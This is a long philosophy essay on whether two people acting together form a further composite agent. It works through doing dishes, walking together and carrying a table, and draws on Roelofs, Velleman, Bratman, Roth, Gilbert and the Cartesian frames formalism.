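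Roelofs (2015), in *Combining Minds*, a doctoral thesis on whether a conscious being could have conscious parts, examines a related kind of inheritance, from a single part to a whole. A car has a dent if its roof has one, and the barrier is at least partly on the doorstep if a protester's foot is. Roelofs calls such properties additive, because having one implies nothing about what else the bearer is like. Systemic properties, by contrast, depend on everything about the bearer. Weighing *exactly* 70 kg is systemic, so the barrier doesn't inherit it from the lighter protester. The barrier can inherit the protesters' joint weight of 150 kg, because it already includes both of them.

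Intentions look systemic, since an intention has to fit with an agent's other plans. Andrea's private plan to phone her mother after dinner doesn't become the whole's plan just because she is a member. A plan that she and Heinrich make together is a better candidate for a plan of the whole, since it at least takes both of them into account.

### Conditions on inheriting a commitment

A whole inherits some properties from its parts only when the parts are connected in the right way. Roelofs borrows an example from the philosopher Uriah Kriegel. Someone who punches Johnny on the nose has punched Johnny but has not punched the galaxy, although the nose is part of both. Roelofs proposes a similar condition for experience. According to *2. Composite Subjectivity and Functional Structure*, a later blog post about the book version of the thesis, a whole shares a part's experience to the extent that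 the experience is sensitive to, controls and coordinates with what happens in the rest of the whole. A person shares their brain's experiences because the brain controls what the person does and registers what happens to them. The solar system does not share those experiences, because the brain has almost no effect on the solar system as a whole.

Roelofs writes about consciousness, but a defender of the argument about the dishes could adapt the idea and say that a whole inherits its members' joint commitment if that commitment governs what the whole does. This condition sensibly excludes the whole consisting of Andrea, Heinrich and the moon, but seems to include the whole consisting of just Andrea and Heinrich, since everything that whole does at the sink is something they do. It also doesn't require their minds to merge. In a comment under the post, Roelofs remarks that two well-trained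 people could control a single robot together with hardly more unity between their experiences than people have in ordinary social life.

But a commitment can govern a thing that doesn't have it. If the protesters decide to shuffle left to cover a side door, their decision governs the barrier's movement, yet it sounds wrong to say that the barrier decided to move. A puppeteer's plan governs a puppet in the same way. The defender will reply that the protesters are parts of the barrier, much as a brain is part of a person, whereas the puppeteer isn't part of the puppet. That difference is real, but it helps the defender only if a whole makes the decisions its parts make, and the barrier example suggests that this is not always true.

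Another doubt comes from Philip Goff's argument about consciousness, set out in *Against Phenomenal Bonding*. Goff holds that, for any group of conscious subjects, one can conceive of exactly those subjects in exactly the same states with no further subject present. The same seems true of commitment, since it is easy to imagine Andrea and Heinrich fully committed to the dishes without any third agent in the kitchen. It is much harder to imagine two people filling a doorway without a barrier there. However, Roelofs points out that Goff himself makes an exception, because he thinks it inconceivable that a replica of a human being could lack rich experience if one microscopic part of it had all the experience that a human being has. If that is right, a whole can inherit some mental properties from its members, and the argument shows only that this doesn't happen in every group.

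Roelofs warns against making the inheritance principle true by definition. "Everything with a square part is square" is false if "square" has its usual meaning, and an empty truth if "square" just means "has a square part". Similarly, the defender could stipulate that a whole is "committed" whenever its members are, but a whole that is committed only in that sense is not thereby an agent.

### Who owes the money?

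Debts are a useful test because lawyers have had to settle who owes what. Suppose two bakers need £20,000 for an oven. If they trade in England as an ordinary partnership and borrow the money, they owe it jointly, and the lender can pursue either of them for the full amount. Their firm is not a legal person separate from them. If they instead set up a limited company and it takes out the loan, the company owes the £20,000. Even if the bakers own all the shares, they owe the lender nothing unless they have personally guaranteed the loan. If the company fails, they lose what they put into it.

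In the partnership, the obligation stays with the members. If joint debts passed from members to the whole they compose, the whole composed of the two bakers would be a further debtor, and English law recognises no such debtor. The company, by contrast, has an obligation that its members don't have, even jointly, so it can't have inherited the obligation from them. The debt was the company's own from the moment someone signed the loan agreement on its behalf.

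In Scotland, a partnership is a legal person distinct from its partners, so the firm owes its debts and the partners are liable for them as well. The partners are liable because the firm is, so the firm doesn't inherit the debt from them. Whether the firm counts as a separate debtor also depends little on the partners' psychology. Two bakers in partnership in Edinburgh could have exactly the same thoughts and intentions as two in Newcastle, and there would still be an extra debtor in Edinburgh, because Parliament wrote the law that way.

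An obvious reply is that debts, unlike intentions, are created by law. A commitment both guides what someone does and makes them answerable if they fail to do it. The debts give reason to doubt that the whole composed of Andrea and Heinrich is *answerable* for the dishes merely because the two of them are, but they don't settle whether the commitment guides the whole as an intention would.

The company is closer to the examples that defenders of group agents tend to use. Stoutland (2008), in *The Ontology of Social Agency*, describes a corporation that aims at a certain level of sales although nobody in it shares that aim, because the figure is a compromise. He also mentions the court case over the faulty fuel tank in one of Ford's cars, which was brought against the Ford Motor Company and not its officers or employees. If Ford or the corporation with the sales target is an agent, it isn't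 because it inherited some attitude from its members.

### Giving the whole a commitment directly

A defender might therefore give up the inheritance principle. The bakers put their company in debt by registering it and signing in its name, so the company didn't inherit the debt from them. Perhaps Andrea and Heinrich can likewise give an intention directly to the whole they compose.

*Joint Action Lecture 06*, also from Butterfill's course, suggests how this could work without paperwork. Children of about two can decide what a teddy wants and act on its behalf. Adults can do the same for an imaginary agent made up of several people. Lucina imagines that she and Charlie are one agent, Lucina-and-Charlie, who intends to finish some task, and Charlie imagines the same. Each then does a share of what that agent would have to do, and so they coordinate. The lecture quotes the philosopher Philip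 Pettit, who thinks that when agents represent themselves in this way, the perspective they adopt is "responsible for generating the very patterns" that it lets people see. So the imaginary agent might become a real one.

A commitment that the members give to the whole has a considerable advantage over an inherited one, because it could differ from the commitment the members jointly hold. A composite agent needs intentions that could differ in this way, and inheritance could never provide them.

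But conferral has limits. People can give a barrier a name by agreeing on one, but they can't give it a weight of 200 kg that way. An intention falls in between. If the protesters declare that the barrier intends to stay until six and they all leave at four, the declaration has achieved nothing. If each of them keeps asking what the barrier needs, fills gaps and turns down lunch, the barrier will at least behave as though it intended to stay. On Daniel Dennett's view, any system whose behaviour people can reliably predict by treating it as a believer really is a believer. A similar view of intention would count the barrier as intending to stay. The lecture raises doubts about Dennett's view, partly because that view ignores how things look to the members.

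According to the lecture, it also can't be just luck that Lucina and Charlie imagine the same agent with the same intention. They normally need to act jointly to bring this about, and on Bratman's account they can do so before any composite agent exists.

A further limit is that the bakers relied on an established practice of having companies. Stoutland notes that people can form a company by fiat only because this practice exists. Banks and courts knew what to do with the bakers' signatures. At the sink, only Andrea and Heinrich are there to recognise the new agent, and if they stop treating it as an agent, nothing else keeps it going.

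### Is there a whole at all?

Both inheritance and conferral need a whole, and some philosophers deny that wholes exist. Cotnoir, in *Composition as Identity*, reports Trenton Merricks's argument that the parts already cause whatever the whole is supposed to cause. In Merricks's example, each atom in a baseball helps break a window, and the atoms' contributions add up to the whole effect. Likewise, each protester pushes back against the crowd, and the pushes together keep the door shut, so there is nothing left for a barrier to do.

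Someone persuaded by this can still say that the protesters collectively block the door. Roelofs formulates a version of the inheritance principle for people who hold this view, which covers what several things have collectively. But if there is no whole to refer to, "it intends" can only mean "they intend", and the members are at most a plural subject. The view would rule out barriers, tables and six-packs as well as composite agents, so it gives no special reason to doubt groups.

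A less drastic option is to say that the whole *is* its parts. Cotnoir quotes Donald Baxter's example of a man who divides his land into six parcels, sells them all, and claims that he still owns the whole. The buyers argue that they jointly own it and that he has nothing left. They seem to be right, which suggests that the land was never a seventh thing in addition to the parcels.

If a whole is identical with its parts, whatever is true of the members is true of the whole. But identical things are supposed to have all their properties in common, and the protesters are two while the barrier is one. Cotnoir describes several replies, including David Lewis's retreat to the claim that composition is only *analogous* to identity and Baxter's view that the number of things depends on how one counts. Even a successful version of the identity view would be of little use for making a further agent,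 because a whole identical with Andrea and Heinrich would have their commitment automatically but wouldn't be an additional agent. A whole distinct from them may be an additional agent, but we would still need to explain how it came to have their commitment.

### Is the commitment counted twice?

Andrea and Heinrich are jointly committed to doing the dishes, and the whole they form is supposed to be committed as well. A critic could object that this counts one commitment as two. Baxter gives the example of a shopper who joins the queue for six items or fewer with a six-pack of orange juice, and is sent away because the cashier counts seven items: six cans and one pack. In *Identity, Discernibility, and Composition*, he writes that treating a whole as something in addition to its parts "opposes common sense".

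Roelofs has a good answer. When a car's roof has a dent, the car has a dent too, but they share a single dent. In *Combining Minds*, a review of the later book, Schwitzgebel (2021) makes a similar point about mass: a person can weigh 70 kg and their brain 1.5 kg, and nobody thinks they must add the two. So the pair and the whole might share one commitment. This also explains why Andrea and Heinrich can remove the whole's intention by cancelling their own commitment, just as hammering the dent out of the roof removes it from the car.

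Some philosophers would object that one agent's state of mind can't also belong to another. Barry Dainton suggests a principle of this kind for experiences. Roelofs replies that it is plausible only for subjects that share no parts, and a whole always shares parts with its members. Schwitzgebel mentions a stricter view, on which nothing conscious can have conscious parts. The corresponding principle for agency would rule out composite agents by stipulation, so a critic would need independent reasons for accepting it.

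Sharing answers the charge of double counting, but it leaves the whole with nothing of its own to act on, because the whole's commitment is then just the members' commitment. When the dishes stay dirty, there is only one failure, and Andrea and Heinrich are already to blame for it. The charge doesn't apply to the bakers' company, because the company owes £20,000 and the bakers owe nothing, so there is only one debt to count.

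## Two people agree to walk together: authority and power over future actions

Andrea and Heinrich agree to go for a walk at six, but it is hard to see how either of them can intend this. An intention settles a question that is up to the person who has it, which is why Heinrich can intend to put on his boots but can't intend that the sun will shine. Whether *they* walk is partly up to Andrea, and if Heinrich's intention settled it, she would have nothing left to decide. Her intention would likewise leave him nothing to decide, so each of them seems to need an intention that the other's would rule out.

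The argument that Andrea and Heinrich can form a further agent began with two claims: each can commit their own future actions, and together they can commit all of those actions. In *How To Share An Intention*, Velleman (1997) raises a puzzle that casts doubt on the second claim. A dean asks what the philosophy department intends to do about a vacancy. Each of its seventeen members can have a preference about how to fill the post, but none can have an intention about it, because the decision is up to the department.

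Sharing a goal is much easier than sharing an intention. Two people might each lift one end of a sofa, hoping the other person will lift the other end. Velleman thinks they don't yet share an intention, because each has decided only about one end, without anyone deciding that the sofa will leave the ground.

### Authority without power, and power without authority

To "settle" what someone will do can mean exercising *authority*, the standing to make a decision that binds them, or *power*, the ability to bring about the action itself.

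If Heinrich decides to get up at five for a run and then sleeps through the alarm, he has the authority to make the decision but lacks the power to carry it out. If Andrea hides his car keys so that he has to walk to work, she has power over how he gets there but no authority, so he breaks no commitment if he finds the keys and drives.

Roth (2014), in *Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity*, points out that each sense gives its own version of the puzzle. If Heinrich's intention has the power to determine what Andrea does, she seems to lose control of her own actions, and if it has authority over her, he seems to be her boss. As Velleman allows, a boss or commanding officer can decide what "we" will do, but people who go for a walk together don't usually have one.

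### "I will if you will"

Velleman's solution uses John Searle's theory that an intention is a representation that causes an action by representing itself as causing it. Velleman argues that a spoken sentence can fit this description. For example, someone too lazy to leave an armchair might say, "I'm going out for a walk." Staying put would now make the statement false, and the wish not to have said something false may be enough to get the speaker moving. This makes the statement a spoken decision rather than a forecast of a walk that was going to happen anyway.

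Two people can make one such statement between them, much as one spouse starts an anecdote and the other finishes it. Suppose Heinrich says, "I'll go for a walk if you will," and Andrea answers, "Then I will." On Velleman's account, this is what happens:

1. Heinrich's statement describes itself as an intention to walk, on condition that Andrea intends likewise.
2. Andrea's statement describes itself in the same way, and her "then" acknowledges that he has already met her condition.
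3. Her statement meets his condition too. Between them, the two statements now imply, with no "if" left over, that they will get both people walking.
4. Neither person wants to have spoken falsely, so both set out.

The statements together represent themselves as causing the walk, and they do cause it. Velleman therefore counts them as one intention that both people literally share. Neither person has decided for the other, because each has made their own walking depend on both of them. If Heinrich had said "I'm going for a walk" and Andrea had said "I'm going for a walk, too," each would have settled only whether they themselves would walk.

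The exact wording matters. Suppose both say "I will if you will" and mean that each will walk if the other walks. Writing *a* for "Andrea walks" and *h* for "Heinrich walks", they have said:

*a* if *h*, and *h* if *a*.

This is true if both go, but it is also true if neither does. They could keep their word by standing in the hall all evening, each waiting for the other to move. Velleman avoids the deadlock with an idea he finds in Gilbert's early work, though she has since disowned conditional intentions. Each person's walking depends on the other's *willingness*, not on the other's walking. Heinrich can be willing while still standing in the hall, and on Velleman's view he becomes willing by saying so. So Andrea would be a little uncooperative if she replied, "Well, I will if you will," because she would be treating him as though he hadn't yet committed himself to anything.

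However, the exchange takes a few seconds, and the walk is at six. Until then, all that remains is each person's memory of what they said and their wish to make it true. Velleman is happy to call this a shared intention but doesn't insist that it is a *single* one, since each person now has a private piece of it. He also denies that two people who make up their minds together thereby come to have one mind. So even if he is right, the only thing Andrea and Heinrich literally share is a conversation that ended before the walk began. A composite agent would need an intention that guides it during the walk, and that intention would depend, as with the dishes, on two people's memories.

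### Does the condition undo the commitment?

Heinrich's intention to walk depends on Andrea's, and hers depends on his, so his intention seems to depend on itself. Roth (2004), in *Shared Agency and Contralateral Commitments*, objects that "I intend to walk if I intend to walk" doesn't settle whether to walk. He imagines two people who each intend to shoot the other if the other intends likewise. These intentions don't commit them to shooting, and it would make at least as much sense for both to drop the idea.

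Rachar (2023) argues in *Conditional Intentions and Shared Agency* that much depends on whether a condition is external or internal to an intention. An *external* condition, as in "If Andrea intends to walk, I intend to walk," only specifies when Heinrich will have an intention. Rachar agrees with Roth that two intentions with external conditions settle nothing. But Heinrich might instead intend to *walk-if-Andrea-intends-likewise*. Because this condition is *internal*, he already has the intention, whatever Andrea thinks, and her intention only activates it. His intention also already constrains him. For instance, he shouldn't lend out his only pair of boots.

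Roth also objects to internal conditions. He compares Heinrich to someone who intends to give you $1,000 so long as they don't snap their fingers in the next minute. They can snap their fingers and keep the money without going against their intention. Similarly, Heinrich can drop his intention to walk. Andrea will see that her condition no longer holds and drop her intention, so his condition will fail too, and he won't have gone against his conditional intention.

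Rachar replies that getting out of a conditional intention is different from fulfilling it. A nurse who intends to change a patient's drip tomorrow if he is still alive doesn't fulfil that intention by killing him, but only makes it moot. Roth, however, had claimed only that Heinrich violates no requirement by dropping his intention, so Rachar needs more than this distinction. He points out that some conditional plans are precautions. Someone who intends to protest if there is more violence may properly try to prevent the violence. A willing companion isn't something to guard against, so Rachar requires people who intend to act together to commit also to not trying to make the other's intention lapse. Heinrich may still reconsider for a good reason, but he can't get out of the walk just by dropping his intention.

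This seems true of most walks, but the argument now depends mostly on the added commitment. The words "I will if you will" don't imply that commitment, since they would fit a precaution equally well.

The word "likewise" also creates a regress. To spell out what Andrea must intend, Heinrich has to mention his own intention, which mentions hers, which mentions his, and so on without end. Velleman answers that two intentions can be alike even in what they leave unspecified, so each can meet the other's condition although nobody could write either of them out in full. Roth objects that this compares the contents of the two intentions before they have any. In Velleman's defence, Rachar cites a notice that a British publisher used to print in its books, which forbids the buyer to resell the book without imposing a similar condition on the next buyer. Readers understand the notice, which doesn't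 fully answer Roth but does show that people can follow a condition of this kind without writing it out in full.

### Predicting what the other will do

Bratman has a different answer. People often intend things that are not entirely up to them, as long as they can predict the rest. Heinrich can intend to get a tan this afternoon if he can count on the sun. So perhaps he can intend that he and Andrea walk if he can predict that she will intend it too.

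Roth argues that predicting what another person will do isn't enough for the two of you to act together. Suppose you care about some political issue but would never get round to joining a demonstration. A friend who knows this suggests lunch in town and a film two hours later. In between, you come across a protest and join in, just as your friend predicted. Your friend intended all along that the two of you would join it, but it is doubtful that you joined it *together*, because your friend was making use of you.

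Since not everyone will share this reaction, Roth adds a second argument. To rely on Andrea's intention, Heinrich must think that it will be effective, which it will be only if he also intends to walk. So he has to predict his own intention before he can form it, and once he has predicted that he will go, he has nothing left to decide.

This argument doesn't work against Bratman's own version, in which Heinrich only has to believe that Andrea will intend to walk *if he does*. Whether they walk then depends on his decision, and Andrea can reason about him in the same way. Velleman concedes in a footnote that Bratman has refuted his original objection to intentions about what "we" will do.

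Story (2020), in *Essays Concerning the Social Dimensions of Human Agency*, is less convinced by Bratman's appeal to the fact that each person's intention lasts only as long as the other's. Story imagines a surgeon who puts a device in your brain, so that you intend that the president give a speech exactly when the president intends to give one. Your intention always matches the president's, but it doesn't settle whether the president gives the speech. This is a good objection to the idea that matching intentions are enough. However, in Story's case the influence runs only one way, whereas Andrea and Heinrich would each give up the walk if the other did.

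Story also objects that each walker's intention is only part of what settles whether they will walk together, as a tyre is only part of a car. Bratman could accept this, because the same is true of many ordinary intentions. For example, Heinrich's decision to drive home is only part of what settles whether he will, because the car must also start.

Bratman, though, explains power. He shows how each of them can reasonably expect their own decision to bring about the walk. Roth objects that Bratman and Velleman both treat the problem this way and leave out authority. If Andrea can predict that Heinrich will be at the door at six, she can plan on it, much as she can plan on the sunset, but the prediction gives her no standing to complain if he isn't there.

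### Acting on someone else's decision

Roth's own solution is to accept that one person can settle what another will do. Suppose a friend has agreed to let you decide where the two of you will have dinner on your birthday. You choose an Indian restaurant, and you both go. If your friend still had to make up their mind, you would only have made a suggestion. Roth thinks that your friend can act directly on your intention, as people act on their own earlier decisions. Someone who decided yesterday to go cycling today doesn't normally decide again before getting on the bike. Communication can carry a decision from one person to another, much as memory carries it forward within one person. Your friend does come to intend to eat at the restaurant, even though you made the decision.

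For this to work, you need authority over what your friend does, and your friend needs what Roth calls an *entitlement* to your reasons. He gives the example of a driver in an unfamiliar city whose passenger has studied the route and says to turn left. The driver turns left to get onto the street that leads downtown, although only the passenger has worked out that this is the way. The driver isn't merely obeying, and would start asking questions if the signs pointed the other way.

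Consent doesn't explain all this. Roth points out that agreeing to do what someone says doesn't give you any reason to trust their judgment. People also don't always consent beforehand. When a stranger at the scene of an accident tells someone to call an ambulance, that person may simply call. Roth suggests that such authority may come with being social creatures, just as people have authority over their own future actions without having consented to it.

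Roth replies to Velleman's worry about bosses that authority between partners is limited and can run both ways. Your friend can object if the restaurant is closed or if you ignored their tastes, and might be the one to decide how you get there. Roth admits that this isn't a complete defence. The driving example shows fairly well that people can act on reasons that someone else has thought through. It is less clear that the passenger can *bind* the driver, since a driver can rely on a satnav in much the same way but lets nobody down by ignoring it.

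If Roth is right, one intention can guide two people, which is closer to a composite agent than anything in Bratman's account. But if Andrea decides on the river path and Heinrich acts directly on her decision, the intention was originally hers. Story, who defends Roth's view, describes his wife telling him over the phone where to look for a document until he found it. He concludes that his actions expressed her agency as well as his own. This describes two overlapping agents, without a third agent made up of both. The case for a third agent would be stronger if the two kept deciding things for each other, so that the plan they followed was no longer either person's own.

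Story notices a gap in Roth's theory when more than two people are involved. If Kim decides that she, Jim and Sarah will go for a walk, Jim and Sarah each have a commitment to Kim, but the theory doesn't explain what commits them to each other. Story's more convincing answer is that among equals, everyone has the standing to hold the others to the plan, whoever announced it. But in that case, Jim's standing to correct Sarah doesn't come from her acting on his intention, because the intention was Kim's.

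### What a pair can choose

Power is easier to add up than authority. Suppose each person chooses between two paths, one by the river and one over the hill.

| | Heinrich takes the river path | Heinrich takes the hill path |
|---|---|---|
| **Andrea takes the river path** | Both by the river | Andrea by the river, Heinrich on the hill |
| **Andrea takes the hill path** | Andrea on the hill, Heinrich by the river | Both on the hill |

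Andrea and Heinrich together have a power that neither has alone, and it is easy to explain. Andrea can choose a row and Heinrich can choose a column, but choosing a single cell takes both of them.

A commitment removes some of these options. If they agree on the river, one cell is left. If they agree only to walk together and to pick the path later, two cells are left, "both by the river" and "both on the hill". This looser agreement leaves both paths open to each of them and rules out only the combinations in which they take different paths, so it can't be split into a restriction on Andrea and a separate restriction on Heinrich. One way to keep it is for one of them to choose a path and the other to follow, as at the birthday dinner.

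Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) formalize this in *Cartesian Frames*. A Cartesian frame has three parts, *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·). *A* is the set of options open to an agent, *E* is the set of possible states of its environment, and the dot is a rule that gives an outcome, *a* · *e*, for each option *a* and state *e*. In the frame for the pair, *A* contains the four combinations in the table, and *E* might contain different kinds of weather. In the frame for Andrea alone, *A* contains only her two paths, and Heinrich's choice becomes part of her environment, along with the weather.

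The framework has names for two ways of getting a smaller agent from a larger one. Andrea is a *multiplicative subagent* of the pair, because multiplying her two options by Heinrich's two gives the pair's four. When an agent commits itself to some subset *B* of its options, the new frame is (*B*, *E*, ·), in which the remaining options lead to the same outcomes as before. The committed agent is an *additive subagent* of the original, because adding the missing options gives back the original. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every relation between an agent and a subagent breaks down into these two kinds.

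This neatly describes what a composite agent could do, but it doesn't show that one exists. A Cartesian frame assumes that its agent can freely choose among the options in *A*. We could write a frame for Andrea and a stranger in Lisbon who has never heard of her, and it would have just as many combinations, but nothing could choose among them.

Commitment in a frame also differs from an everyday agreement in that it removes the options outside *B*. When Heinrich agrees to walk by the river, he can still sit on the sofa instead. His agreement gives Andrea some authority over what he does at six, while the frame describes a case in which power over future actions already matches authority over them.

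### When one of them turns back

Andrea has authority over her part of the walk and Heinrich has authority over his. To have authority over a joint walk, each must also give the other some say over their own part. Between them, two neighbours who separately decide to walk by the river at six have authority over all of their walking, but neither owes the other anything. Velleman's exchange of conditions, Roth's direct action and Gilbert's joint commitment are different accounts of how people give each other this say.

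A whole that got its authority only from Andrea and Heinrich could not have more authority than they have together. If Heinrich has already promised to look after his sister's children at six, agreeing to a walk with Andrea doesn't release him from that promise. The two of them also can't commit a neighbour to come along, and binding people who join a group later takes more than an agreement of this kind.

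Suppose that halfway along the river Heinrich sits down on a bench and says he is going home. The pair loses the power to finish the walk together. What happens to its authority depends on whose theory is right. On Gilbert's view, no party can cancel a joint commitment alone, so the commitment stands and Heinrich is violating it. Roth thinks people can sometimes withdraw alone if they have a good enough reason, although the others may challenge them. On Bratman's account, the shared intention is over, though Heinrich may still owe Andrea something on other grounds.

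Heinrich's refusal is like a change of mind, except that only part of the supposed agent has changed its mind, while Andrea still wants to go on. A defender of composite agents could instead compare Heinrich to a leg that gives way, since a walker whose leg fails may still intend to reach the bridge until they find out they can't. But Heinrich made the decision to walk together with Andrea, and a leg has no part in a walker's decisions.

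This doesn't show that the pair was never an agent. Heinrich's decision to run at five also depended on what he would be willing to do when the alarm went off, and he is still an agent. But when he oversleeps, he can put the alarm clock across the room the next night. When he refuses to get up from the bench, only Andrea can try to get the pair going again, and only by persuading him. If he says no, nobody else can do his share, whereas a rambling club that loses a member at the same bench can carry on to the bridge.

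## Two people lift a table: must an agent have a human body to intend human tasks?

Andrea and Heinrich want their oak dining table upstairs. It is too heavy for either of them, so they agree to carry it together. Suppose this agreement does create a composite agent. That agent would have two heads, four legs and a gap in the middle, and someone might doubt that such a thing could intend to carry furniture. The doubt can be set out as an argument:

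1. Carrying a table, washing up and walking are tasks for a human body.
2. An agent can intend to do only what it takes itself to be able to do.
3. The whole composed of Andrea and Heinrich does not have a human body.
4. So, unless it is mistaken about itself, it can't intend to do these things, and only its members can.

Stoutland, who believes that groups can be agents, accepts something close to this. He holds that social agents can't walk, jump or perform other bodily actions, and therefore can't intend to. Yet he also says that when two people hold up a long board to nail it in place, they perform one action as a social agent, and neither performs it alone. Holding up a board seems as bodily as jumping, so unless Stoutland is contradicting himself, there must be some important difference between the two.

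### Results and movements

The most likely difference is in what counts as having done the task. Getting a table upstairs is a *result task*. All that matters is that the table ends up there because of what the agent did, so a removal firm could lift it through a window with a crane. Winking is a *movement task* because closing one eye is part of what winking is, so it can't be done by other means.

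Many household tasks are closer to the first kind than the objection assumes. Dishwashers wash dishes and forklifts lift tables, although neither intends to. Walking is closer to the second kind, but horses walk too, so it requires legs but not a human body. The man o' war swims, although it isn't shaped like the polyps that make it up. The first premise is therefore false for carrying and washing up, and too strong for walking.

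A critic could fall back on a more general view, which Stoutland calls the standard story. On this view, every physical action consists of an agent's moving his or her body, and "getting the table upstairs" merely describes some of those movements by their effect. Only individuals can move their bodies directly, so only individuals act. Stoutland replies that when he wrote his own paper, he moved over many days in ways that had nothing in common except that they were part of writing it. The writing explains the movements, so he thinks it is a mistake to say that the writing consists of them. He thinks a company's decision to shrink explains its employees' letters and meetings in the same way.

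This is a fair point about how to describe actions, but it doesn't establish who the agent is. A critic can agree that a plan to move the table explains what the four hands are doing, and still say that the plan belongs to Andrea and Heinrich rather than to a further agent.

### What the ability condition rules out

Schmid (2009), in *Plural Action*, introduces the second premise with a story about President Kennedy's visit to Cape Canaveral. Kennedy asks a technician what his task is, and the technician answers that it is to land a man on the moon and bring him back by the end of the decade. People retell the story because no single technician could do that.

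Schmid's version of the condition is weak, because even the faintest hope of success is enough to meet it. Someone who knows that a restaurant opens at six can't intend to have lunch there at noon, but a sniper who knows he is a terrible shot can still intend to hit his target. People can also intend something impossible if they don't realise it is.

Kirk Ludwig offers a counterexample even to this. A driver is certain that his car's battery is dead, turns the key because someone asks him to, and the engine starts. Ludwig thinks it would be wrong to say that the driver started it unintentionally. Schmid answers that the driver, whatever he believed, must have felt there was some chance, because the confidence that intending requires is an emotion and not a belief. If so, composite agents might be unable to intend anything, since they may not have emotions. But that would be true whatever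 the shape of their bodies, and it would also prevent a parliament from intending to pass a law.

In the table case, the ability condition is harder for each member to meet than for the whole. Heinrich knows that he can't carry the table by himself, so he can intend to lift his end but not to carry the table upstairs, just as the technician can't intend to land a man on the moon. The same is true of Andrea. The conclusion that "only its members can" intend the task is therefore false if it means that each of them can, though it may be true of the two of them together. But if they can hold the table up together, the whole they compose presumably can too, because holding something up, like blocking a doorway, is a physical property that does seem to pass from members to a whole.

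Schmid finds three kinds of answer to the question of who intended to land a man on the moon, all drawn from ordinary talk about what people do together. People may name a collective, as when they say that Parliament passed a law; a powerful individual, as when they say that Caesar defeated the Helvetii; or several individuals who intend something jointly, such as friends going for a walk. Schmid regards the last case as the most basic. If he is right, Andrea and Heinrich can, as a plural subject, intend to carry the table. The ability condition then gives no reason to add a composite agent, although it doesn't exclude one.

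### Whose hands are they?

The third premise is true in that the whole doesn't have *a* human body. It has two as parts, and so it has four hands as parts too. But a thing can contain a hand without being able to use it, just as Velleman's philosophy department, with its seventeen members, presumably contains seventeen noses but can't blow any of them.

Andrea can simply move her own hand, but she has to ask Heinrich to move his. The composite seems to be in an even worse position, since it can't do anything with Andrea's hand unless she decides to move it. A defender might answer that Andrea moves her hand only through nerves and muscles she knows little about. But Andrea, unlike her nerves, has plans of her own, and she might let go of the table to answer her phone.

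It may be more useful to ask what the hands respond to. When Heinrich's end dips on the stairs, Andrea's hands adjust to keep the table level, much as one person's left hand adjusts to the right. The four hands work rather like the hands of one agent, but only until the table is down and Andrea's hands stop responding to Heinrich's.

But hands can respond to each other in this way without belonging to one agent. Butterfill describes two antisocial people who wash their own dishes side by side in a cramped communal kitchen. They may anticipate each other's movements and work around each other, although they aren't doing anything together. So the hands on the stairs show that the composite, if there is one, has what it needs to carry a table, but whether there is one depends on the commitment behind the carrying.

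### Tasks that no individual can do

Stoutland also makes the converse point that some tasks are beyond any individual, such as passing a law, which takes a parliament, or playing a Mozart symphony, which takes an orchestra. He contrasts these with moving a piano, which one person could do with enough strength. Schmid similarly distinguishes marrying, which logically takes two people, from building a house, which takes several only because individuals aren't strong enough.

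Andrea has the wrong kind of body for playing a symphony by herself, since she can't bow forty instruments at once. So she can't intend to play one by herself, but nobody would infer that she has no intentions. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that having the wrong kind of body prevents a composite from being an agent.

Stoutland's two examples are beyond an individual for different reasons, though. The main obstacle to playing a symphony alone is that one body can do only so much at one time. A patient musician could record every part separately, combine the recordings, and might then claim to have played it. However patient, one member of a parliament could not pass a law alone, because the institution's rules require the votes of others.

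Stoutland infers that a string quartet performs a single action of its own, besides the four actions of its players, because its harmonies can't be divided among them. He knows that some philosophers accept this premise but reject the inference, saying that there are only four actions, of a kind nobody could perform alone because each player listens to the others and tries to blend with them. The example of the football fans makes this view hard to rule out, since their blocking of the road can't be divided among them either, yet it requires no further agent.

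### Emulating a body with four arms

The human-body objection also applies to Gilbert's formula, under which Andrea and Heinrich must emulate a single body that intends to carry the table upstairs. If that means an ordinary human body, the formula is bad advice, because one person faced with an oak table would drag it, unscrew the legs or give up.

Butterfill makes this complaint in *Joint Action Lecture 05*. People often act together because two bodies can do what one can't, such as take both ends of a table or look for berries in two places at once. Even at the sink, Andrea and Heinrich do better to take advantage of being two than to pretend to be one animal.

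Gilbert, however, has in mind a body that can have more parts than an ordinary human one. The lecture quotes her as saying that people can emulate a body with several noses and mouths and extra limbs, eyes and ears. Elsewhere she describes five people pushing a car uphill as though they were one "ten-armed, ten-legged individual". A body with four arms and four legs could carry the table by both ends, just as Andrea and Heinrich do, so the objection about tables fails. The berry example is harder to answer, because no connected body can search both sides of a wood at once. Gilbert could allow a body in two separate pieces, but "emulate a single body" would then mean little more than "coordinate well".

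Blomberg (2021), in *Intentional cooperation and acting as part of a single body*, argues that "agent" is not an adequate substitute for "body". He imagines two people moving a heavy table, each thinking of the pair as parts of a single agent. One wants to walk in single file, and the other wants to walk side by side. Thinking of themselves as parts of one agent doesn't rule out one shoving the other into position. A company, for example, can act through guards and locked doors that control its own employees. But the parts of a properly functioning body don't work against each other, so people who mean to act like parts of one body won't shove each other.

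Blomberg considers a cave explorer who uses her right arm to force her left arm through a narrow gap. He restricts his claim to properly functioning bodies partly because of cases like this, although the explorer's body seems to be functioning properly. But his proposal is about how the parts of a body coordinate and doesn't require the body to have any particular shape. Gilbert also offers a wording that leaves out the body, so the human-body objection doesn't apply to it. In that version, the parties commit themselves to producing a single instance of intending through what each of them does.

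### Tennis and the tango

Some activities need two participants, no matter how many arms each has. *Joint Action Lecture 05* points out that under Gilbert's formula, two people who intend to tango are committed to emulating one body that intends to tango. Tennis raises the same problem, since a single body has no opponent.

Gilbert answers that if Sally and Tim intend to play tennis, they are jointly committed to intend as a body to produce "a single instance of a tennis game" in which the two of them are the only participants. She treats a walk for two the same way, and presumably would a tango.

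In effect, this turns tennis into a result task. A single body can't play both sides of a match in the ordinary way, but it can bring about a match between two people, as a parent does by booking a court and driving the children to it. But the parent doesn't play, whereas Sally and Tim intended to play. Gilbert can reply that her formula requires the game to come about through the actions of each of them, so they must produce it by playing. That is a good reply, but if the body produces a game by having two of its parts play each other, it looks very much like a collective. In a passage quoted in the lecture, Gilbert stipulates that the body is "non-collective". She may have to give up either that stipulation or the idea that the body plays.

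Sally and Tim each hope to win, but the body they emulate has no side in the game. It can intend that there be a proper game, played by the rules and to the end, but only the individual players intend to win.

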